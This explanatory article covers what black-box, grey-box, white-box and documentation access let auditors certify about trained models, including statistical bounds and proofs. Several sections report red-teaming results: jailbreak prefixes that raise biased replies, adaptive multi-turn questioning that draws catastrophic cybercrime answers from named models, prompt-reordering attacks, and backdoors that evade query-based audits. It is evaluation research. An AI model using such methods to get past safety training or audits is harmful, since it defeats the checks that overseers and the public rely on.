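# What Black-Box, API and White-Box Access Make It Possible to Certify about a Trained Model's Behaviour

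## What is a behaviour certificate, and what degrees of access are there?

A behaviour certificate is a piece of evidence about a trained machine-learning model, together with the conclusion it supports about how the model behaves. People who rely on a model they did not build need such certificates. For example, a hospital may buy software for reading X-rays, or a regulator may check a hiring tool for discrimination. What they can conclude depends a good deal on what the model's owner lets them do. The hospital may have only the vendor's test report, while the regulator may have the right to send the tool made-up applications and look at the scores. The vendor's own engineers can inspect the model's internals and change them.

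Shen introduced the term in *Trust in AI* (2022), while arguing against the widespread view that people can trust only models whose workings they can interpret. He proposed collecting and grading evidence of how a model behaves. His framework is useful whichever side one takes in that argument, because it separates the evidence, the conclusion and the model's intended use, which discussions of trustworthy AI often conflate.

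### The model as a function

Shen follows statistical learning theory, the mathematical study of what a system can learn from data, and treats a model as a function *f* that turns inputs into outputs. Training sets the numbers inside the function, which determine what *f* does once training ends. A chatbot can answer the same question differently on two occasions because of a random number generator, but one can count the generator's starting value, the seed, as part of the input. Given the same input and seed, *f* returns the same output anywhere and at any time. A failure that somebody finds therefore remains a fact about the model until someone changes the numbers. Shen grants that this holds in practice only as far as the tester controls the seed and the rest of the input.

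He also counts the ordinary code around the learned part, such as steps that prepare the input or edit the output, as part of *f*. So a chatbot with a filter on its answers is a different function from the model alone, and a certificate for one does not automatically hold for the other.

Four terms for what goes on inside a model come up constantly:

- Weights, or parameters, are the numbers that training sets.
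- Activations are the intermediate numbers that the model computes, layer by layer, as it processes a particular input.
- Gradients are rates of change: they show how much an output or an error would move if one nudged a weight or a part of the input.
- Token probabilities are the chances that a language model assigns to each possible next token (a word or a piece of one) before it picks one.

### Evidence, conclusion and contract

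Formally, a behaviour certificate is a pair (evidence, conclusion). In one of Shen's examples, the evidence is that a trained model has an average loss (a measure of its errors) of 2.1 on a new data set, and the conclusion is that its expected loss is 2.1 on the distribution the data came from. In another, the evidence is a training image that the model classifies correctly when upright but wrongly when rotated. The conclusion is that rotation can change the model's answer, and probably does so for other images too.

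Shen calls these interactive certificates, because they come from running the finished model. Non-interactive certificates come from the model's design, its training details or existing records, without new runs. For example, a network might consist of self-attention layers (layers in which every part of the input can draw on every other part) with no information about position, followed by an average. Its architecture alone is enough to prove that reordering its inputs doesn't change its output.

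Every certificate concerns some task on some data, even if neither is stated. A task here is any computable measure of a model's behaviour on given inputs, such as accuracy, fairness between groups or consistency under rewording.

Whether a certificate is of any use depends on what somebody wants to rely on the model for. Shen writes this down as a contract with three parts:

*C* = (*D*, {*T*₁, …, *T*ₖ}, *S*)

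*D* is a distribution of inputs, the *T*s are tasks, and *S* is a rule for success that returns 1 if the model does well enough on those tasks and inputs, and 0 otherwise. For the hospital with its X-ray software, *D* might be the chest scans its patients will need next year. The tasks might be the share of tumours the model finds and the difference in that share between women and men. If the hospital requires a share of at least 90 per cent and a difference of at most three percentage points, *S* returns 1 when the model meets both requirements.

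The certifier's problem is to judge

P(success | certificates),

the probability that *S* returns 1, given all the certificates to hand. Shen calls this the contractual trustworthiness score. He means it as a subjective likelihood and gives no formula for computing it, so two people can look at the same certificates and arrive at different scores. A score also covers one contract and no more. The same model can deserve a high score for accuracy and a low one for fairness, and a real application will usually need several contracts.

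Shen took the idea of a contract from Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2020). In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, they hold that trust in an AI system is always trust that it will keep to some contract, and that any discussion of trust must make the contract explicit. Shen generalised their account of what causes justified trust, making the central product an understanding of the model's behaviour, which may or may not lead to trust.

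Not everything people want from a model fits this format. Shen admits that it is hard to express adherence to ethical principles as a computable function of a model's behaviour, and that some researchers favour interpretability for this reason. He answers that people should do the work of defining what they want. But as Jacovi and colleagues point out, fairness already has several formal measures, each of which captures a different aspect of what people mean by the word, and no solution satisfies all of them. A model can pass *S* and still be unfair in a sense that the contract left out. More access to the model does not help with this, because the contract itself omits part of what its writers wanted.

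### Estimation and inference

If the hospital has plenty of labelled scans from its own patients, it can run the model on them and measure performance on the contract's tasks directly. Shen calls this estimation, in the statistical sense of calculating a property of a population from a sample. The main uncertainty is sampling error, which shrinks as the sample grows. If the hospital has no such scans, or cannot yet say which tasks matter, it must use surrogate data, perhaps scans from elsewhere, to draw conclusions about its own patients, which is inference. This adds uncertainty about how similar the two populations are, which collecting more surrogate scans cannot resolve. Shen advises estimation wherever possible.

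In practice, the line between data from actual use and surrogate data is less clear than the definitions suggest. Jacovi and colleagues note that anyone who validates a model on data assumes that the underlying distribution hardly shifts over time. Strictly speaking, last year's scans from the same hospital are surrogate data for next year's, so somebody has to argue that the patients and the scanners have stayed much the same. Another drawback of data from actual use is that nobody controls what they contain. A test set is less realistic, but people can design one to check a single contract, such as equal performance for people of different races.

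### Average-case and worst-case certificates

An average-case certificate bounds how often a model fails on inputs from a stated distribution. A worst-case certificate guarantees something about every input in a stated set. If a model fails on one input in a million, a test on 1,000 random inputs has a 99.9 per cent chance of finding no failures. That result is good evidence that failures are rare, but it doesn't show that the model never fails. The difference hardly matters for a spam filter, but it matters a great deal for a chatbot whose users are looking for a phrasing that gets past its safety rules.

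Evidence also bears differently on the two kinds of claim. A single failing input refutes a worst-case claim, but successes on only part of the input set don't prove it. More generally, *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) states that a finite number of queries gives no guarantee about a black-box system without further assumptions. A known limit on how fast the output can change as the input changes would help, because each test would then also cover nearby inputs.

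Some certificates mix worst-case and average-case guarantees. Shen's examples include distributionally robust optimisation, a training method that can keep the average loss below a stated value on every distribution within a fixed distance of the training distribution. The bound holds even for the worst of these distributions, but it limits only the average loss over inputs, so the model can still fail badly on a particular input.

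Average-case certificates have a weakness of their own when a situation is rare in testing and common in use. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* turns this into a theorem (*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026)

 derives each of its bounds from first principles). Let ε be the share of test inputs that come from the rare situation and *m* the number of tests, so that *m*ε is the number of such inputs one can expect to see. When *m*ε is around one or less, every black-box estimate of the model's safety in use has an error that cannot fall below a certain floor. Choosing each query in the light of earlier answers does not remove the floor.

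### Three grades of quality

Shen grades certificates on three qualities, each on a five-point scale. Correctness is how well the conclusion follows from the evidence. Relevance is how closely the certificate bears on the contract. Understandability is how well the certificate's users can follow the evidence, reasoning and conclusion. A mathematical proof might score 5 for correctness but only 1 or 2 for relevance and understandability. A result on held-out data, which the developers kept back from training, might score 4 for both correctness and relevance, and laypeople find it easier to follow.

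His example of poor correctness comes from medicine. Developers of early deep-learning models trained them on data from one hospital, A, and wrongly concluded that the models would perform well at another hospital, B. The good results on held-out data from hospital A were sound evidence, but only that the models worked on that hospital's patients and equipment.

The narrower certificate is correct, but it now has little relevance to the contract that a doctor at hospital B cares about. Without contract data, a certifier can often make the certificate more relevant only by claiming more than the evidence supports. The solution is to collect new evidence, in this case scans from hospital B. Shen also suggests a statistical test of whether the contract's inputs look like draws from the certificate's distribution. Such a test can expose a mismatch, but passing it with a small sample is only weak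 evidence of a match.

He presents the scores as illustrations and gives no procedure for assigning them. Two graders could therefore easily disagree, which makes the scores more useful as a checklist than as a measurement.

### Two ways of dividing access

Shen divides access to a model into levels. At level 0, a person does not know that the model exists, although it may be making decisions about them. At level 1, they know about it and can run it in a limited way, for instance through a web page that caps the number of queries. At level 2, they can run it at will but cannot see inside it, so they can measure its performance on any task and data set. At level 3, they can also see the internals, which lets them answer questions about what the model has learned and how it reaches its decisions. A person can have different levels of access to different models. For example, a member of the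 public has level 2 access to Google Translate but level 0 access to advertising systems that Google runs without their knowledge. Shen argues that level 2 is necessary and sufficient for judging whether a model deserves trust.

Casper and colleagues, who write about outside audits and argue that rigorous ones need more than queries, divide access by what the auditor may see and do:

- Black-box access is the right to design inputs, send them and analyse the outputs.
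- Grey-box access adds limited internal information, such as token probabilities or some of the activations.
- White-box access is full access to the system, including weights, activations, gradients and the ability to fine-tune, that is, to train the model further.
- De facto white-box access allows an auditor to run any white-box procedure indirectly, through an interface, without being able to copy the weights.
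- Outside-the-box access is access to information about development and deployment, such as training data, source code, documentation and the results of internal tests.

Later work still uses these terms. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026), for example, uses the distinction between black-box, white-box and outside-the-box access to set out what evidence an auditor can use beyond test results.

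The two schemes correspond only roughly. Black-box access covers both level 1 and level 2, because its definition sets no minimum number of queries. Grey-box access matches none of the levels. Level 3 resembles white-box access, but it also requires some success in using that access to understand the model. Shen reserves level 3 for models that people would call transparent or interpretable, and an auditor can have every weight of a large language model and still be unable to explain how it arrives at an answer.

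### Which forms contain which

Anyone with the weights can compute the token probabilities by feeding an input through the layers, obtaining a raw score (a logit) for each possible next token, and rescaling the scores so that they add up to one. The probabilities don't determine the weights, since many different settings of the weights could produce the same probabilities on the inputs tested. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, therefore rank weight access strictly above access to token probabilities, which they rank strictly above black-box access. They compare a black-box auditor to someone who may crash-test a car, and an auditor with the weights to someone who may also inspect every component.

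*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) also treats black-, grey- and white-box access as cumulative and outside-the-box access as separate. But each level includes the ones below it only when they all concern the same function. An auditor who has only a chatbot's weights cannot reproduce the commercial product, with its filters and hidden instructions, and also needs black-box access to the product.

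Information about development is separate because, as Cen and Alur explain, the same training data can lead to many different models, depending on the architecture, learning algorithm and settings, and these models may differ in accuracy, fairness and robustness. The same training procedure can also lead to many models. An auditor who has read all the data and code may have found warning signs, but usually cannot say how the particular model will behave. The weights, in turn, contain no readable record of the training data, and an auditor cannot learn from them what the developers intended or which problems the developers already knew about.

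Access to deployment data is separate from access to the model. The weights determine what *f* does with each input, but they don't show which inputs the hospital's patients will supply next year. Without contract data, even an auditor with full white-box access is still doing inference. An outsider with black-box access can do estimation if they have a good sample of that data.

Authors define these categories differently. Casper and colleagues count fine-tuning as white-box access. Brundage and colleagues count custom fine-tuning as outside-the-box access, along with "helpful-only" models, which are versions that developers have not trained to refuse harmful requests. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) counts fine-tuning on custom data as grey-box access and helpful-only models as black-box access.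 A statement that an evaluator had "grey-box access" therefore means little without a list of the operations the developer allowed.

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, tested how far each of these three resources can make up for another. They trained small neural networks, called probes, to do an auditor's work, and varied how deep into the model each probe could see, how many queries it received and how many parameters it had. When the probes had to estimate the gap in average predictions between two groups, on 1,650 small classifiers, extra queries and larger probes helped more than deeper access. Access was decisive on another 1,500 classifiers, where the probes had to detect whether a developer had passed off the model's response to a different input as the real one. With four language models of 24 to 72 billion parameters, the probes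 had to detect lies, and only the first step into the hidden layers made a crucial difference. The classifiers in the fairness test took five-number inputs and learned from synthetic data, so the exact trade-offs between resources will not carry over to a commercial model. The finding that the most useful resource depends on the task is more plausible, because estimating an average requires many outputs and a swapped response can look ordinary from outside the model.

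Charnock and colleagues are more doubtful about substitution. They distinguish access to the model, information about it and time for the evaluation. Their example is a backdoor, a hidden trigger for bad behaviour, which is very hard to detect through queries alone, even for evaluators who have the full data set. This does not contradict the experiments, which examined trade-offs between access, queries and computing power and did not involve documents.

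The table lists the certificates that each form of access permits. Contract data have their own row because they can accompany any form of access that allows running the model.

| Access | What the certifier can do | Certificates it permits | What remains out of reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 0 | Nothing, for lack of knowledge that the model exists | None | Everything |
| Outside-the-box information alone | Read training data, code, documentation and internal test results | Non-interactive certificates: properties that follow from the design, and recorded test results | Behaviour that neither the design nor the records settle |
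| Limited runs (level 1) | Send a few inputs | Individual examples, an occasional counterexample, loose average-case bounds | Precise failure rates |
| Black-box access at will (level 2) | Send any number of chosen inputs | Average-case certificates for any distribution the certifier can sample, counterexamples, results on new tasks | Worst-case guarantees without further assumptions, unless the certifier can test every input in the set |
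| Grey-box access | Also see token probabilities or some activations | The same certificates, often from fewer queries, and tasks that need probabilities | Whatever the provider withholds |
| De facto white-box access | Run procedures on weights, activations and gradients through an interface | Most white-box certificates | A copy of the weights to keep and retest |
| White-box access | Inspect, copy and alter the model | Stronger searches for failures, evidence from internal workings, worst-case certificates where a proof is feasible | The history of development and the inputs the model will meet in use |
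| Contract data, with any right to run the model | Test on samples from the intended use | Estimation in place of inference | Situations too rare to appear in the sample |

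## What can be certified without running the model?

A hospital considering X-ray software it cannot yet run can ask the vendor for documents such as a test report, a description of the network or an account of how it was trained. Each can support a non-interactive certificate. Shen lists several kinds, which differ considerably in how broad their conclusions are and in whether anyone has proved them.

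### A reported test result

The most familiar evidence available without running the model is a reported loss on held-out data, which estimates the model's expected loss on the training distribution. Someone had to run the model to measure this loss, but others can use the result without running it themselves.

That person does need to know how many scans were held out and how the developers used them. With *n* independent examples, the reported loss typically differs from the expected loss by an amount proportional to 1/√*n*, so a figure from 100 scans is about ten times less precise than one from 10,000. If the developers compared fifty versions of the model on the same scans and reported the best result, the choice depended partly on luck, and the reported loss is probably too low. Testing the chosen version on a further set of scans that played no part in the choice avoids this problem.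 Even then, the certificate covers only average-case performance.

### Proofs from the architecture

A description of the network can support a much stronger conclusion. For example, one can prove that self-attention layers without position information, followed by an average, ignore the order of their inputs. The proof needs two definitions, which *Set Transformer* (2018) also uses. A function is permutation-equivariant if reordering its inputs reorders its outputs in the same way, and permutation-invariant if reordering its inputs leaves its output unchanged.

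Let *X* be a matrix with one row for each input item, for instance a patch of an image. A self-attention layer multiplies *X* by three weight matrices to get the queries *Q*, the keys *K* and the values *V*. It then computes

A(*X*) = softmax(*QK*ᵀ/√*d*) *V*,

where *d* is the width of a row and softmax turns each row of scores into positive weights that add up to one. Reordering the items means multiplying *X* by a permutation matrix *P*, for which *P*ᵀ*P* is the identity matrix. *Spatial Priors via Space Filling Curves* (2026) proves equivariance in these steps:

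1. The queries, keys and values become *PQ*, *PK* and *PV*.
2. The scores become *PQ*(*PK*)ᵀ = *P*(*QK*ᵀ)*P*ᵀ, which are the same numbers with rows and columns reordered.
3. Softmax treats each row separately, so the weights undergo the same reordering and become *P* softmax(*QK*ᵀ/√*d*) *P*ᵀ.
4. Multiplying by *PV* cancels *P*ᵀ*P* and leaves *P* A(*X*).

A single layer is therefore equivariant. *On the Geometry of Positional Encodings in Transformers* (2026) extends this to the whole stack by induction, since each layer receives its usual input in a new order and returns its usual output in that same order. The final average does not depend on order, so *f*(*PX*) = *f*(*X*).

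The proof does not depend on the values of the weights, so its conclusion holds for every input and every network of this design, however well or badly trained. This makes it a worst-case certificate that needs only documentation. It does not establish accuracy, because a network that answers "no tumour" to every scan is also permutation-invariant. Permutation invariance also means that, without position information, a network of this design cannot tell "dog bites man" from "man bites dog".

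The certificate does not apply to ordinary chatbots. Their attention layers usually have a causal mask, which lets each token use only itself and earlier tokens, and *Transformer Dissection* (2019) proves that attention with such a mask is not permutation-equivariant. *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings* (2025) explains that models with a causal mask can store position information even without position embeddings. An auditor who read "no position embeddings" in the documentation without asking about the mask could issue a false certificate.

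Developers can also design a language model to ignore the order of chosen parts of its prompt, such as the options in a multiple-choice question. *Set-LLM* (2025) describes a design that replaces the usual position encoding and causal mask with versions that keep only the order information the model should have. The proof that the order of those parts has no effect assumes exact arithmetic. On real hardware, adding the same numbers in a different order can give slightly different results, and these errors build up over many layers. The model therefore has to run at higher numerical precision for the guarantee to hold.

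Other facts about a model's design can also support claims about its behaviour without anyone running it. Cen and Alur recount that when the social media platform X published the structure of its recommendation system without the weights, the public could see that half of a user's content came from accounts the user followed. Shen's list includes models with a known biological equation built in, whose predictions should respect that equation on any data, though an auditor should check that the learned part of the model cannot cancel out the built-in part. Proofs about the behaviour of a particular set of weights require white-box access.

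### Augmented and robust training

Developers often train image classifiers on rotated and recoloured copies of the training images (data augmentation). Shen certifies that the model's output on any image will stay roughly the same under the kinds of rotation and colour change used in training. This is reasonable to expect but unproved, and "roughly" is not quantified. Training lowers the average error over the images and angles used, so the model can still fail on particular images. If training used rotations of up to 15 degrees, there is little reason to expect stable output at 90.

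Training on the hardest variations instead of random ones may help. *PEARL* (Liang Chen, Li Shen and colleagues, 2025) studied language models that receive a few worked examples in the prompt. An attack that only reordered the examples succeeded nearly 80 per cent of the time on LLaMA-3. To counter this, the researchers trained the language model on difficult orderings generated by a second network. This made the attacks less effective in experiments, but unlike the Set-LLM design, it gives no proof that order cannot matter.

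PEARL builds on distributionally robust optimisation, whose bound on the average loss over nearby distributions is a real guarantee under the right conditions. In Shen's example, the robust training value, and hence the bound, is 1.6, and the χ²-divergence measures the distance *r*. For a training distribution *P* and another distribution *Q*, it is

χ²(*Q*‖*P*) = E_*P*[(*q*/*p* − 1)²],

where *q*/*p* is how many times likelier an input is under *Q* than under *P*. If *Q* is a subgroup that makes up a share α of the training population, the divergence works out at 1/α − 1. A bound with *r* = 4 therefore covers every subgroup that makes up at least a fifth of the population, including subgroups that nobody thought to name.

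The bound depends on three conditions that the short certificate leaves out. The value of 1.6 has to hold for the training distribution, not just the training scans, because a model that has memorised those scans can do worse on new patients. *Q* must not contain inputs that never occur under *P*, as scans from a new type of machine may well be, because the divergence is then infinite. Someone also has to argue that next year's patients lie within distance *r*, which cannot be established from the training records. Certifiers who can run the model can compute related bounds for shifted data from their own test results.

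Some training details support no certificate but can help an auditor decide what to investigate. According to Cen and Alur, one of the objectives behind Facebook's News Feed around 2017 gave "reactions" five times the weight of "likes". The company's data scientists later found that posts which drew angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. An auditor who saw the weighting on paper could have questioned it earlier.

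### An auditor with only records

Many audits start from what a model has already done. New York City's Local Law 144 requires yearly bias audits of automated hiring tools. Its rules call for historical data and allow test data only when there is too little historical data for a statistically significant result.

Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Outcome Indistinguishability*, analysed what auditors can detect with records and with greater access. They imagine a medical board that audits a program for predicting whether patients will survive five years. The board cannot check one patient's probability directly, because each patient either survives or doesn't. It can ask whether the program's probabilities could pass for the real ones. For each patient, the board receives a file and an outcome, which is either what really happened or the result of a coin toss weighted by the program's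 prediction. The program is outcome-indistinguishable if, for every test *A* in a given class,

|Pr[*A* accepts a real outcome] − Pr[*A* accepts a simulated outcome]| ≤ ε.

There are four versions of this requirement, which differ in what the board may see:

- No access: the board sees only the patient's file and the outcome.
- Sample access: it also sees the program's prediction for that patient.
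- Oracle access: it can also query the program about any other patient, real or invented.
- Code access: it receives the full code of the program.

The first two describe an auditor with records. Oracle access corresponds to black-box access at will, and code access roughly to white-box access.

Passing with no access is essentially equivalent to multi-accuracy, a fairness requirement. A predictor is multi-accurate if, for every group in a chosen collection, its average prediction is within a small error α of the group's true rate of positive outcomes. One such group might be women over 60. The equivalence comes from using a test for each group that accepts when the patient belongs to the group and survived. The test's acceptance rates on real and simulated outcomes differ by the group's share of the population times the error in the group's average prediction. For a group that makes up 5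 per cent of patients, an error of ten percentage points produces a difference of only half a percentage point, so detecting errors in small groups requires a small ε.

Sample access corresponds in the same way to multi-calibration, which also applies to each prediction value within each group. Among the women over 60 to whom the program gives a 70 per cent chance of survival, about 70 per cent should survive. (The definition leaves out values that are very rare within the group.) This is stricter than requiring accurate group averages. If every patient really has a 50 per cent chance and the program randomly assigns each of them 0 or 100 per cent, its group averages will be about right, but about half of the patients given 100 per cent will die.

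### How hard it is to pass

Dwork and colleagues measure the size of a predictor or test by the number of logic gates in a circuit that computes it. For tests of size *s* with no access or sample access to the predictor, some predictor of size O(*s*/ε²) always passes, however complicated the real causes of survival are. For tests with oracle access that make at most *q* queries each, the paper's construction gives a predictor of size *s* · *q*^O(1/ε²). If we ignore constants, at ε = 0.1 the predictor is 100 times the size of the tests in the first case and *q*¹⁰⁰ times in the second.

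The difference comes from how the predictor is built. The algorithm starts with a simple predictor, searches for a test that can tell its outcomes from real ones, and uses that test to correct it. It repeats this until no test succeeds, which takes O(1/ε²) rounds. With oracle access, each test needs answers from the current predictor, so the corrected version must contain up to *q* copies of the previous one, and its size can grow by a factor of *q* each round. For code access, the paper's bound is doubly exponential in a polynomial of 1/ε.

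A better construction could not avoid this growth altogether if, as is plausible, the time needed to count cliques of *k* points in a network of *n* points grows like *n* to a power proportional to *k*. A clique is a set of points that are all connected to each other. Under this assumption, Dwork and colleagues prove that there are populations for which tests running in roughly cubic time defeat every predictor that lacks the time to count such cliques. Code access lets the board simulate queries, so the result applies to the top two levels.

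The proof divides the population into groups whose outcomes follow functions that are increasingly hard to compute. A test for one group can query the predictor about patients in an easier group and combine the answers, which lets it check results it could not compute alone. A predictor therefore has to get the hard functions right to pass.

### What queries add to records

An auditor who can send queries can run stronger tests than one who has only records and the same computing power. Dwork and colleagues use this to argue that auditors of risk scores, such as those used in courts, should have at least query access.

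They also show that the extra power comes from choosing queries to suit the case at hand. If the board must send all its queries in advance and may keep only a short summary of the answers, any predictor that passes a suitably large class of sample-access tests, each no bigger than the board's own, will also pass the board's test. This result applies only to testing whether outcomes look real. An auditor may also want to know whether the program uses a particular field in the file, and even queries planned in advance can provide information about that which records lack.

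Records contain the prediction for a smoker with a certain tumour, but not the prediction for the same file with "smoker" changed to "non-smoker", unless a non-smoking patient happens to match in every other field. With queries, the board can change the field and resubmit the file. Suppose a file has 100 yes-or-no fields filled in at random, and the program answers yes or no. The chance that a million records include two files that differ only in the smoking field is less than one in a billion billion. If changing that field flips the answer for half of all patients, ten pairs of queries on randomly chosen patients have a 99.9 per cent chance of revealing it. Real patients resemble each other more than random files do, so an auditor can compare near-matches in the records, but must assume that their other differences don't affect the prediction.

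Dwork and Tankala (2025) describe this limit more generally in *Efficient and Private Property Testing via Indistinguishability*. For yes-or-no functions, the properties that an efficient test can check from a small number of random labelled examples are essentially those that depend only on the function's averages over the parts of some fixed, easily computed division of the inputs. The selection rates for men and women that the New York audits must report are averages of this kind, but whether a hiring tool would score the same application differently if the applicant's sex were changed does not depend only on such averages.

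The hardness result for outcome indistinguishability shows only that some difficult populations and tests exist, so a commercial program may well fail an audit based on records alone. Passing the audit does not show that the predicted probabilities are close to the true ones, because a wrong model can satisfy every test of limited size. The board also needs real outcomes, which take five years to collect for predictions of five-year survival.

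The theorems cover predictors of binary outcomes and do not apply directly to language models. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (Cao and Vempala, 2025) proves a related result for text, using recurrent networks, which read a text token by token and carry a memory forward. If training minimises next-token prediction error for a suitably chosen network size, then no test of bounded size that looks at *k* tokens at a time can reliably tell the model's text from the training documents. This is a non-interactive certificate, because it derives behaviour from the training objective. But most current language models are transformers, and ordinary training is not guaranteed to reach the minimum. The tests also examine only text and cannot query the model, so the theorem does not show how much queries would add.

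## What can be certified by running the model on chosen inputs?

A certifier who can run the model doesn't have to rely on existing records. Testing the model on random inputs gives an average-case certificate. The certifier can also get a worst-case certificate from queries alone by adding noise to the inputs, but that certificate applies only to a modified version of the model.

### Bounding a failure rate

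The average-case procedure has five steps:

1. Fix a distribution of inputs and a rule that marks each output as a pass or a failure.
2. Choose the number of tests, *n*, and an acceptable risk of error, δ, which is often 5 per cent.
3. Draw *n* inputs independently from the distribution.
4. Run the model on each input and count the failures, *k*.
5. Report an upper bound *U* on the model's failure rate, calculated so that the procedure gives too low a bound at most a share δ of the time.

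The observed rate *k*/*n* may be too low by luck, so the last step adds a margin. In 1963 Wassily Hoeffding proved a simple inequality that supplies one. If *p* is the true failure rate, then for any margin *t*

Pr(*p* − *k*/*n* ≥ *t*) ≤ exp(−2*nt*²).

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for *t* gives

*U* = *k*/*n* + √(ln(1/δ)/(2*n*)).

Hoeffding's bound also works for scores anywhere between 0 and 1. However, its margin is the same size whether failures are common or rare, which makes it loose for models that seldom fail. For pass-fail tests there is an exact method, which Clopper and Pearson published in 1934. Their upper bound is the failure rate θ at which *k* or fewer failures would occur with probability exactly δ:

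Σᵢ₌₀ᵏ C(*n*, *i*) θⁱ (1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = δ,

where C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* tests out of *n*. If the model never fails, only the first term remains, so (1 − θ)ⁿ = δ and *U* = 1 − δ^(1/*n*). At 95 per cent confidence this is close to 3/*n*. So 3,000 independent prompts without a failure support the conclusion that the failure rate is below about 0.1 per cent.

| Tests | Failures | Exact upper bound (95%) | Hoeffding's upper bound (95%) |
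|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 5.8% | 17.3% |
| 300 | 0 | 1.0% | 7.1% |
| 3,000 | 0 | 0.10% | 2.2% |
| 3,000 | 3 | 0.26% | 2.3% |
| 3,000 | 300 | about 11% | about 12% |

The 95 per cent is a property of the procedure. A model that fails on exactly one prompt in 1,000 has about a 5 per cent chance of passing all 3,000 tests. The probability that a particular model meets the limit also depends on what else the certifier knows about it.

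With a small sample, a model can fail certification even when its observed error rate is well below the limit. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) tests rules for when a language model should decline to answer, with a limit of 15 per cent on one type of error. Under one rule, Gemma 2 2B made no such errors in 41 cases, which gave an upper bound of 7 per cent. Qwen2.5-3B made one error in 28 cases, a rate below 4 per cent, but its upper bound was 16 per cent, so it did not meet the limit. Certifying a failure rate of at most one in a million takes about three million tests without a failure, and some failures are too rare to find by sampling.

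### Certificates for language models

A group at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign has applied the exact method to language models in a series of papers. The first systems were called QuaCer, for "quantitative certification". *Quantitative Certification of Bias in Large Language Models* (2024) introduced QuaCer-B, which later became LLMCert-B. *Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs* (Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues, 2025) explains that LLMCert-B measures whether a model's replies differ in a biased way when only the gender or race of a person in the prompt changes.

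Each certificate starts from one set of matching prompts, such as requests to complete the same sentence about a profession for a man and for a woman. The certifier draws 50 random prefixes, adds each one to both prompts, and uses an automatic detector to compare the replies. This produces a 95 per cent interval for the probability of unbiased replies in a minute or two.

The researchers certified nine models. In one test, the prefixes mixed instructions from known jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to bypass a model's safety training. Over 250 sets of prompts about gender, the interval for GPT-4 averaged 0.80 to 0.96, although the model had given unbiased replies 99.8 per cent of the time without a prefix. For Mistral-7B, the figures were 0.22 to 0.42 with prefixes and 100 per cent without. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did well in both conditions, and its interval with prefixes averaged 0.92 to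 1.0. These models are now old, but the comparison shows how much a certificate can depend on the distribution of prompts.

In *How Catastrophic Is Your LLM?*, Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) extended the method to conversations. For each of 68 harmful goals, in chemistry and biology or in cybercrime, they generated 100 related but less harmful questions. They then linked questions with similar meanings, so that a random path through the links made a plausible conversation. In one version, the next question depends on the model's last reply and tends to move further from the goal after a refusal and closer to it after an answer. The exact method still applies because the certifier fixes the rule for choosing questions in advance and draws each conversation independently.

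The researchers sampled 50 conversations for each goal and type of conversation and used GPT-4o to judge whether any reply was catastrophic. When they drew cybercrime questions at random and sometimes added jailbreaks, the median 95 per cent interval for the probability of a catastrophic reply was 0.72 to 0.94 for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.03 to 0.21 for Claude Sonnet 4. The interval for Claude Sonnet 4 rose to 0.20 to 0.47 when the questioner adapted to the model's replies. So a low rate on one distribution of attacks is weak evidence of a low rate on another.

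Amazon's Nova Premier had a median interval of 0 to 0.071 in the same two cybercrime tests. This is the interval for 50 conversations without a failure, the best result possible with that many conversations. Its upper end is above the 5.8 per cent in the table because a two-sided interval splits the 5 per cent risk of error between its two ends. With 50 samples, testers can establish that a model is dangerous, but not that catastrophic replies are rarer than about one in 14.

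Both studies used a program to judge the replies. Another approach is to generate questions whose answers the certifier already knows. *Decoding Intelligence* (2024) does this for reading comprehension with QuaCer-C, which builds questions from a knowledge graph, a database of facts and the links between them. *Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) presents a programming language for describing distributions of questions and uses it to test models that answer questions about images. A driving simulator draws the scene, so the certifier knows whether there is a barrier in the road.

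With 200 scenes per test, the researchers certified that Qwen2-VL-7B correctly judges a right turn to be possible between 78 and 88 per cent of the time in clear weather, and between 3 and 10 per cent in heavy rain. The turn was possible in every scene, so the model could err only by being too cautious, though the researchers describe the heavy-rain result as a critical safety risk. The bound may be sound, but the task measures only this kind of mistake. A model that always answered "yes" would have scored perfectly and been more dangerous on the road.

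### What the bound depends on

A sampling certificate applies to a whole configuration. Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026) set out the conditions in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, which certifies models that check the outputs of other models. The following must stay the same between certification and use:

- the weights of the model that generates the outputs;
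- the decoding procedure, meaning the settings for picking tokens from the model's probabilities;
- the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions;
- the distribution of users' prompts.

If any of these changes, someone has to collect a new labelled sample and recalculate the bound. The distribution can include any kind of prompt, including jailbreaks and long conversations, as long as the prompts in use come from the same distribution as the test prompts.

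Confidence thresholds chosen to limit errors on one set of prompts can fail to do so on another. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which five models answered only when their stated confidence exceeded a threshold. The thresholds were chosen on ARC, a set of science exam questions, with a limit of 20 per cent on wrong answers. When the same thresholds were applied to TruthfulQA, whose questions play on common misconceptions, all five models exceeded the limit, by between 1.3 and 30.6 percentage points.

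The result also depends on the decoding procedure and any filters. In a *Lumos* experiment on leaking private email addresses, the exact method put the chance of a safe reply from Qwen-3 (4B) at 0.94 to 0.99 under default settings. The average interval was 0.52 to 0.76 with a tool that uses token probabilities to cover everything the model could generate. LLMCert-B turned off Gemini's filters, so its certificate covers only the unfiltered model.

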